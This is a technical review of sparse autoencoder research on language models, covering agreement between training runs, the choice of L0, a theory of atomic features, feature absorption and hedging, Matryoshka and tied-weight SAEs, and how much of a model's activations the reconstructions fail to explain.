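At 5 million, the reconstructions already preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. By then, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but nearly all of those latents pointed in clearly different directions from their partners. An SAE can therefore produce good reconstructions long before its latents have settled.

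These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside a comparison between two full-size runs. If two SAEs trained on 500 million vectors with different seeds shared only 30 or 40% of their latents, then 29% would be close to the most that any amount of data could achieve. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Shared starting weights would make the agreement higher than it would be between independent runs.

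Ghosh and colleagues prove that with enough data, training on part of the data set gives the same latents as training on all of it. But their theorem assumes that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it, so it can't show whether either assumption is true.

The choice of data matters as well as the amount. The researchers also trained SAEs on activations picked to be as far apart as possible, rather than sampled at random. These SAEs had higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstructions were generally worse.

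### A wrong L0 gives wrong latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of features actually present. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy.

Below that value, training can favour a latent that points in the wrong direction. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and half of the inputs that contain feature 2 also contain feature 1. The SAE can use only one latent per input. If the latent for feature 2 points exactly along that feature, the squared error is 0 when feature 2 is alone and 1 when both are present, or 0.5 on average. Turning the latent 32 degrees towards feature 1 increases the error for feature 2 alone to 0.28 but cuts the error for the pair to 0.11. The average falls to 0.19, so training favours the turned latent.

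Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this effect in synthetic data with five perpendicular features, two of them present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features turned towards the first feature. When they made the first feature tend not to occur with the others, those latents turned away from it. They suggest that, in a language model, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

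With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Someone choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it lowers the error.

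An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but less thoroughly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 started too high and fell to 11 during training recovered the right features, but one whose L0 started too low never fully recovered them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 at which pairs of decoder directions have the smallest average absolute cosine similarity. In their synthetic data, this minimum falls at the true L0, because at other values latents mix features, and latents that mix the same features have similar directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the estimate matched the L0 at which SAEs did best on sparse probing. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

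This makes agreement between seeds harder to interpret. TopK SAEs agree more when fewer latents may fire, but a low L0 also causes latents to mix features. The pressure to mix comes from the data and affects every run in the same way, so sparse SAEs may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. A researcher who chose L0 to maximise agreement might end up with reproducible latents that each combine several features.

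### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues give the most developed reply to this evidence. They accept that dictionaries differ, but argue that the dictionaries would differ even if the network had a fixed list of true features. Their theory starts from the model behind the classical uniqueness theorems, in which the representation of an input x is an exact sparse sum of feature directions, f(x) = A z(x). The model has M "atomic" features, whose strengths z(x) are never negative, and at most K of these strengths are nonzero on any input.

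The theory's own uniqueness theorem, unlike Hillar and Sommer's, lets the size of the dictionary vary. It considers any dictionary B with m directions, at most k of them active at a time, that reproduces every representation exactly. Two conditions apply:

- Different sparse combinations must give clearly different representations. Formally, ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. The atomic dictionary has to satisfy the same condition with K in place of k.
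- The inputs must be rich. For every set of K features, their strengths have to vary so freely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

Then B is the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if any one of these holds:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

So if a sparse atomic description exists, no exact description can use fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many on some input. The theorem still allows larger dictionaries that use K or more latents at a time, including ones with surplus compounds. It also counts the largest number of active latents on any input, whereas SAE training usually rewards a low average.

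Real SAEs are smaller than the atomic dictionary, if there is one, and they reconstruct imperfectly. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the list of recovered features gets longer and the most common come first. The theorem requires that the dictionary's sparsity limit equals K, that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, that no feature occurs only in the company of another, and that strengths are spread out.

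Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who must describe their surroundings with a very small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk". The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work just as well and suit more situations.

The guarantee is weak. If the probabilities fall in proportion to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the width, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover about ten times as many. Peng and colleagues recovered far more than that in simulations and suspect a stronger theorem is possible.

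They also prove a version for hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "dog" never occurs without its parent, "pet". This leads to a new explanation of feature splitting, in which the splitting can disappear as the dictionary gets wider. With room for one latent, an SAE learns one that fires for all pets. With room for two, it learns one for dogs and one for cats, each of which also contains the "pet" direction, and no latent fires for pets in general. With room for three, it can learn the parent and both children.

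### Three tests of the theory

The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which people use for tasks such as search. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of about 90 million texts. They let more latents fire in the wider SAEs, from 32 up to 128.

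The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have matches in all larger ones. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (decoder similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. At the larger widths, latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

This is strong evidence that widening a dictionary doesn't replace everything in it, but weaker evidence that the persistent latents are indivisible. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so a compound of two features in equal parts could pass as a match for either. Peng and colleagues describe a compound latent in the dictionary of 2,048 latents, which combines "starts with ab" (0.85) and "starts with a" (0.36). Its similarity to the widest dictionary's "ab" latent must be about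 0.85, well above the threshold.

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different datasets share the features common in both. Between 26 and 59% of latents matched across five training sets, some of which overlapped. The researchers compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Those directions matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in about 1%, so similarity between the datasets doesn't by itself explain the SAEs' agreement.

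The third prediction is that wide enough dictionaries contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species by finding the latent that best detected each label. Average detection at every level of the hierarchies was best in the two widest dictionaries, though some parents disappeared and then came back as the dictionaries widened. The table shows how the best latent for words that start with "a" changes with dictionary width, giving the share of words in each of four groups on which it fires.

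| Width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The return of the parent is the most surprising of the predictions, since feature splitting would suggest that broad latents disappear permanently. But greater width may not have caused the return, because the parent no longer disappeared when the researchers let 128 latents fire in the narrow dictionaries too. They infer that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*.

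On the first test, however, the same change to 128 active latents lowered the share of the 4,096 latents that persisted in all larger dictionaries from 73 to 59% for Gemini and from 69 to 64% for Nemotron. A single setting may therefore not give the best result on every test, and researchers still have to find the "appropriately chosen sparsity" by trial.

### How 30% and 70% can both be true

Paulo and Belrose report that 30% of the latents in one SAE's dictionary of 131,000 reappear in another of the same size. Peng and colleagues report that about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 reappear in larger ones. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. For Gemini, the 70% amounts to 2,974 latents, or about 2% of the widest dictionary, and the test doesn't show whether the other 98% would reappear with a different seed.

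Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs of equal width trained from different seeds, and these results reduce the difference between the two studies' findings. All the SAEs in this table are TopK SAEs except those of Leask and colleagues.

| Study | Network | Width | Similarity measured on | Shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | Decoder | 92% |
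| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder | 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Several | Decoder | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

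Dictionary size explains much of the difference. On the Gemini embeddings, agreement drops from 92% to 54% as the dictionary grows, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. Their stricter rule, which also compares encoders, probably lowers their figures further. The data also differ, since an embedding summarises a whole text, while a language model's activations describe one token in its context.

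As width increases, the *share* of latents that recur falls, but the *number* rises. On the Gemini embeddings, the number rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, and 30% of the Llama dictionary is about 39,000 latents. Paulo and Belrose emphasise the falling share and conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow. The same numbers would also arise if wider SAEs recovered more features, followed by an ever longer tail of unsettled ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

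The two views differ on which latents should fail to recur. The recovery principle predicts that they will be the rare ones. Unstable latents do fire less often on GPT-2, and on Pythia the latents that fire most often recur in every run. But Paulo and Belrose also found that a significant number of unmatched latents fire more often than typical matched ones, which the recovery principle doesn't explain.

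Researchers could do much to settle the question by training SAEs on a single layer of a language model at widths from about 4,000 to 131,000, with several values of L0 and several seeds for each. They would apply one matching rule throughout, with a threshold of perhaps 0.9 so that a compound doesn't match one of its parts, and sort the latents by how often they fire. If the theory is right, then at a suitable L0 the common latents should recur across seeds and persist at every greater width, and only rare ones should vary. If common latents kept changing between runs with nearly equal losses, either the layer has no such list of features or SAEs don't recover it. The constant C has no known value, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how often a latent must fire to count as common.

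## Latents checked against labelled concepts

Two dictionaries can share a latent that misses some of the inputs it seems to describe. To find such gaps, researchers need a concept whose presence or absence they know for every input. Spelling provides one, because a short program can check whether each token in a vocabulary starts with S, whereas people would disagree about which sentences are sarcastic or deceptive.

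### First letters

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test hundreds of SAEs in *A is for Absorption*, which they later presented at NeurIPS 2025. Most came from Gemma Scope, had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and covered the layers of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers also trained their own on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt showed the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", for which the correct answer was D. The researchers examined the activations at the token "dog".

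For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the others.

No SAE's latents matched the probes' F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the letter's tokens on which it fires). Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off on synthetic data. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0.

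### A latent that misses "short"

In one of the layer 3 SAEs, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" as an S word and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and its top examples are all variants of "short".

The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the probe's direction to the reconstruction as the main latent does.

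Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they first took the S component out of the "short" latent, removing what was left had no significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S therefore passes through a latent that would be labelled "the word short".

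This is called feature absorption. A general latent fails to fire on certain cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary feature splitting. In another of the SAEs, the latent for L had split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a search for L latents would find both. With absorption, some of the information about S is in latents for particular words, where nobody would look for it.

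### Why training favours absorption

Suppose "starts with S" occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with "short" on 5%. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. "Short" never occurs without S. With one latent per feature, the SAE uses two latents for the word "short". With absorption, the "short" latent points halfway between the two directions and the S latent switches off:

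z_S = ReLU(x_S − x_short)

z_short = √2 · x_short

The table compares the values of the S latent and the "short" latent, in that order.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| S alone | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| S and "short" | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.414 |
| **Mean L0** | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Mean L1** | | 0.30 | 0.271 |
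| **Recall of the S latent** | | 100% | 80% |

Absorption, like the invented pair latent for two independent features, keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers the sparsity penalty under either L0 or L1. The pair latent had to be added to the dictionary as a third latent, but absorption needs no extra latent. The word "short" always starts with S, so the "short" latent can include the S direction without introducing errors.

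An L1 penalty also rewards each small step towards absorption. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the S direction, the penalty on inputs with both features is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.414 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decoder directions that need not have length 1.

They also trained SAEs on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two independent features. A BatchTopK SAE, whose loss has no L1 term, did the same on a slightly larger set of features. The classical uniqueness theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only when some inputs contain the specific feature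 without the general one.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, the SAE needed the general feature's latent to correct the reconstruction. With both features at full strength, that latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the latent didn't fire at all. The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either, since the general latent still fired too weakly when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

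### Measuring absorption

To measure how common absorption is in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents by adding latents to a classifier one at a time, as long as each new one raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps a split into capital and lowercase letters from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
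3. On each of these tokens, find the latent whose removal most harms the model's answer.
4. Count a case of absorption if that latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. Every SAE tested had some absorption. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, and it differed a lot between letters.

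Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the latent for words starting with "a" regained its coverage in their widest dictionary. The two results may be compatible, since Peng and colleagues let more latents fire in wider dictionaries and used embeddings instead of a language model's activations. In both studies, general latents had fewer gaps when more latents could fire.

The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature's direction. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that layer, the model has already moved the spelling information from the word to the position where it gives its answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

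*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) widened the measure to include weak firing and shared absorption. Its version can compare how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, instead of removing latents, so it works at every layer. Unlike removal, this comparison doesn't give direct evidence that the absorbing latent affects the model's answer.

### A label can fit every example and still miss cases

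In the worked example, the S latent fires only on tokens that start with S, but it misses a fifth of them. Reading the latent's top examples, or even every example on which it fires, would not reveal the missed tokens. To find them, someone would have to start from a list of S tokens and check which ones activate the latent. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied has a similar gap at the prefix "al-", which absorption could explain.

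Such gaps also affect attempts to change a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name a different first letter by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. The edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. If a latent for deceptive behaviour had similar gaps, it would be an unreliable detector, and nobody has a complete list of deceptive texts to test it on.

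Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

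Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for gaps without using labels. They had language models write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Many latents with a clear meaning often failed to fire, and human raters confirmed that the missed texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as width increased in all seven SAE variants tested. That fits absorption, but the test doesn't show why a latent doesn't fire. The latent may have a narrower meaning than its examples suggest.

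### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption causes a different problem, which they call feature hedging. When a dictionary has no room for one of two correlated features, the latent for the other takes in part of the missing feature's direction.

The S and "short" example shows why, if the dictionary has room for only one latent. A latent that points exactly along S reconstructs inputs with S alone perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 when "short" is also present, for an average of 0.050. Turning it by an angle θ towards "short" changes the average error to

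0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the angle is about 13 degrees. The latent then contains S and about a quarter as much of "short". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on two features with exactly these frequencies and got the same proportion. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the turned latent fires on the same inputs as before.

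Hedging resembles the effect in *Sparse but Wrong*, where latents mixed in each other's features because too few could fire at once, but it happens because the SAE has too few latents in total. If two features tend not to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent takes in a negative amount of the other feature. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it recovered correlated features correctly as long as neither implied the other.

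| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One always or nearly always implies the other | Any correlation |
| Features with a latent of their own | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | It misses cases | Its direction includes another feature |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

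Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the new latents. Any old latent that had contained part of a feature the new latents now represent should lose that part. In one SAE, the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

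On Gemma 2 2B, old latents changed most in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. The change was smaller in wider dictionaries but still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. The researchers subtracted the change along random directions to allow for noise. Activations vary more along learned directions than along random ones, so this comparison is lenient, and a small positive result is only weak evidence of hedging.

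### Matryoshka training

A designer who makes the dictionary wider reduces hedging but risks more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to get general and specific latents from a single dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested levels. Apart from the usual small term for dead latents, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the levels:

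L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone.

Suppose the S latent is in the first level and the "short" latent is in a later one. On "short", the first level's squared error is 1 if the S latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the first level then reconstructs nothing. Absorption would therefore raise the first level's average error from 0.05 to 0.10, which probably outweighs the gain in sparsity.

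The table compares this SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The absorption rate also counts tokens on which the main latents fire too weakly, so 0.49 doesn't mean that they fail to fire on half of all tokens. The reduction is still large, and the loss of explained variance is small. Training took about 50% longer. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and another that fired on female names without gaps.

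Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs and also found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on several tests grew with dictionary width. They also did much better than the alternatives at spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but those gains are less secure because Chanin later advised researchers to abandon these two tests. Chanin's audit didn't cover the absorption measure, because that measure diagnoses one failure and isn't meant as a general score.

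The first level of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. In the worked example, the first level can lower its error from 0.050 to 0.038 by turning the S latent towards "short". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave the levels different weights in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel at the right weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

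When the three specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. Even with the best compromise weight, the general latent still included a little of the most common feature and lost a little of its coverage to the rarest. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger level improved sparse probing over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low.

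### Tied weights

A simpler remedy is to tie the weights by using the same direction for a latent's encoder and decoder. Absorption depends on a difference between the two. The S latent's decoder points along S, but its encoder also subtracts "short" so that the latent can switch off. With tied weights, the latent can only measure the activation along its own direction, which is 1 whether or not "short" is present. It therefore can't fire on the other S words and stay off for "short".

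In toy models, tied SAEs recovered the general and the specific feature correctly, both with four perpendicular features and with ten features in nine dimensions. Reconstruction was no longer exact in the second case. A language model's features overlap in far more complicated ways, and an encoder that differs from the decoder can help cancel the interference. Tying also doesn't reduce hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and the decoder in the same way.

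### Other concepts and the limits of probes

Few concepts are labelled as completely as spelling. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on absorption comes mainly from first letters, and mostly from one language model. First letters may also be unusual, since each begins thousands of tokens that otherwise have little in common.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, took labels from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into families such as fruit. They use "absorption" for something else, the replacement of the members' latents by one latent for the family. In their model, each member's direction is the family's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. When k members are present, separate latents cost kλ in sparsity penalty, while a family latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The family latent is therefore cheaper when

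λ > α²k/(k − 1)

That is never the case with a single fruit (k = 1). To study larger k in a real network, the researchers combined stored activations for up to four words.

In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the balance between family and member directions followed the order the theory predicts, including on families set aside for testing. But adding a member's direction to the activations raised the model's score for the family as much as adding the family's own direction did. The experiment also doesn't measure whether a latent for fruit fails to fire on "apple", so absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense remains largely untested on these families.

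Even for spelling, the probe's direction is only a proxy for what the network uses, since the network might read first-letter information in some other way, or not at all. Chanin and colleagues' experiment on the "short" latent is better evidence, because removing that latent significantly lowered the model's score for S only when the latent still contained its S component.

As with the Einstein latent, though, the network might have a single feature for "short" whose direction happens to overlap with S. The gap in the S latent would then reflect the network. The gaps differ greatly between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer, so they depend on how researchers train the SAE. This doesn't show which SAE is closer to the network, because Matryoshka training rewards general latents whether or not the network has general features. In the toy models, the ordinary SAE is clearly wrong,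 since the researchers made the two features separate. Deciding between the two SAEs for Gemma would require evidence of how the model uses the S direction in ordinary text, and these prompts only test spelling.

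## What a dictionary leaves out: reconstruction error, dead latents and dense latents

Bricken and colleagues estimated how much of a layer their dictionary explained by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the language model predicted text. This test mainly concerns the third part of the claim about true features, that the dictionary is complete.

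### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

The usual measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. Many studies convert the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

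Here L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when the activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues reported a score of this kind, 79%.

The score is most misleading for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Setting it to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so L_zero is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq objects that nobody can tell from the score how good a reconstruction is without also knowing the model's original loss and the zero baseline. A commenter on the post imagines a model whose loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeroed activations. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of the loss. By the same formula, assigning equal probability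 to 50,000 possible tokens, regardless of the text, would give a loss of 10.8 and recover 20%.

### Converting the loss into training compute

A language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so researchers can estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the loss of a model with an SAE in place. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and an SAE with 16 million latents in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Although the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

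Both figures can be true. Suppose, for example, that the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, and keep the commenter's values of 2 for the original model and 13 for zeroed activations.

| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.07 | 99.4% | 50% |
| 2.24 | 97.8% | 10% |
| 2.52 | 95.3% | 1% |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 0.03% |

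The exponent is only an illustration. Converting for a real model takes a lot of work, because researchers have to know how the loss of smaller models in the same family depends on compute.

Gao and colleagues' 10% was the best result Bushnaq knew of. Extrapolating from published scaling curves, he guessed that inserting most SAEs makes a model perform like one trained with 1% to 10% of the compute, or less, though he could not rule out that some do much better. These estimates are for one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, and the loss in performance may add up.

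The compute figure gives a better sense of how much worse the model's predictions get than the percentage of loss recovered does, but neither the tenth of the compute nor the 79% of the loss is a measure of how many features the dictionary found.

Researchers can also reduce the damage by changing the language model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark kept an SAE fixed and trained a small adjustment to the model's weights so that the model worked better with the reconstructions. According to a summary by IAIFI, Tegmark's research institute, this removed 30 to 55% of the performance loss. But the model adapted to the dictionary, so the improvement doesn't show that the dictionary captures more of the original network.

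### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

The damage from a reconstruction error depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 Small's activations with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee measured the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may miss important parts of what the model represents.

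The comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies that moved the activations in the direction of the difference between two real activations. This is probably because real activations hardly vary along most random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so later layers may respond only weakly to changes in those directions. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as other errors of the same size along directions in which activations vary.

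### Dark matter

Engels and colleagues call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to explain "dark matter". They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used linear regression to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. The regression accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. For the error vector itself, including its direction, the figure ranged from 15 to 72%, with lower values for wider SAEs and those with a higher L0.

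This lets them split an activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + r

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, B is the matrix fitted by the regression, Bx is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error.

The split is useful because different failures should end up in different parts. Suppose a network has two perpendicular features and the SAE has a latent only for the first. The error is then the second feature's contribution, which is a linear function of the activation. If the SAE has both latents but the second fires only above a threshold, the error is the second feature's full contribution below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear function can match. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the linear error consists mostly of features the SAE hasn't learned, along with a dense component that no sparse dictionary can learn. They attribute the nonlinear error mostly to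 mistakes by the SAE.

At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error, as one would expect if they learned some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the variance. In some other layers it fell a little, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Wide and narrow SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If these trends continue, a wider dictionary alone will not remove the error.

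To check that the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are modest. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out the nonlinear error also makes the predictions worse.

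The explanation of where each part comes from is less secure. The method worked in a simulation that treated an SAE's reconstructions as the true activations and added known amounts of dense noise and SAE mistakes. Its estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. The method failed when the researchers built the activations from random directions instead, so it depends on features being arranged roughly as the latents are.

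A slower and more accurate encoder reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, by contrast, computing better latent activations for a learned dictionary fixed most of the problem. A better encoder can't correct a latent that points in the wrong direction, so it may have helped there because their SAE had already learned nearly the right directions.

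A later study, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), supports the idea that part of the linear error consists of missing features. It trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. On that text, its SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable. A dictionary that covers only one subject apparently has room for more of that subject's features.

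### Would a wide enough dictionary remove the error?

For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variance was best described by a constant plus a term that shrinks as the SAE gets wider. Under their formula, SAEs with 32 active latents would leave at least about 20% of the variance unexplained, however wide they were, and SAEs with 128 would leave at least about 18%. They suggested that the constant might come from unstructured noise in the activations, but they didn't settle the question. Features that occupy several dimensions are another possible source.

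The constant describes the widths they tested and can't be a true limit, because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent. The uniqueness theorems exclude this kind of trivial solution by limiting the dictionary's size.

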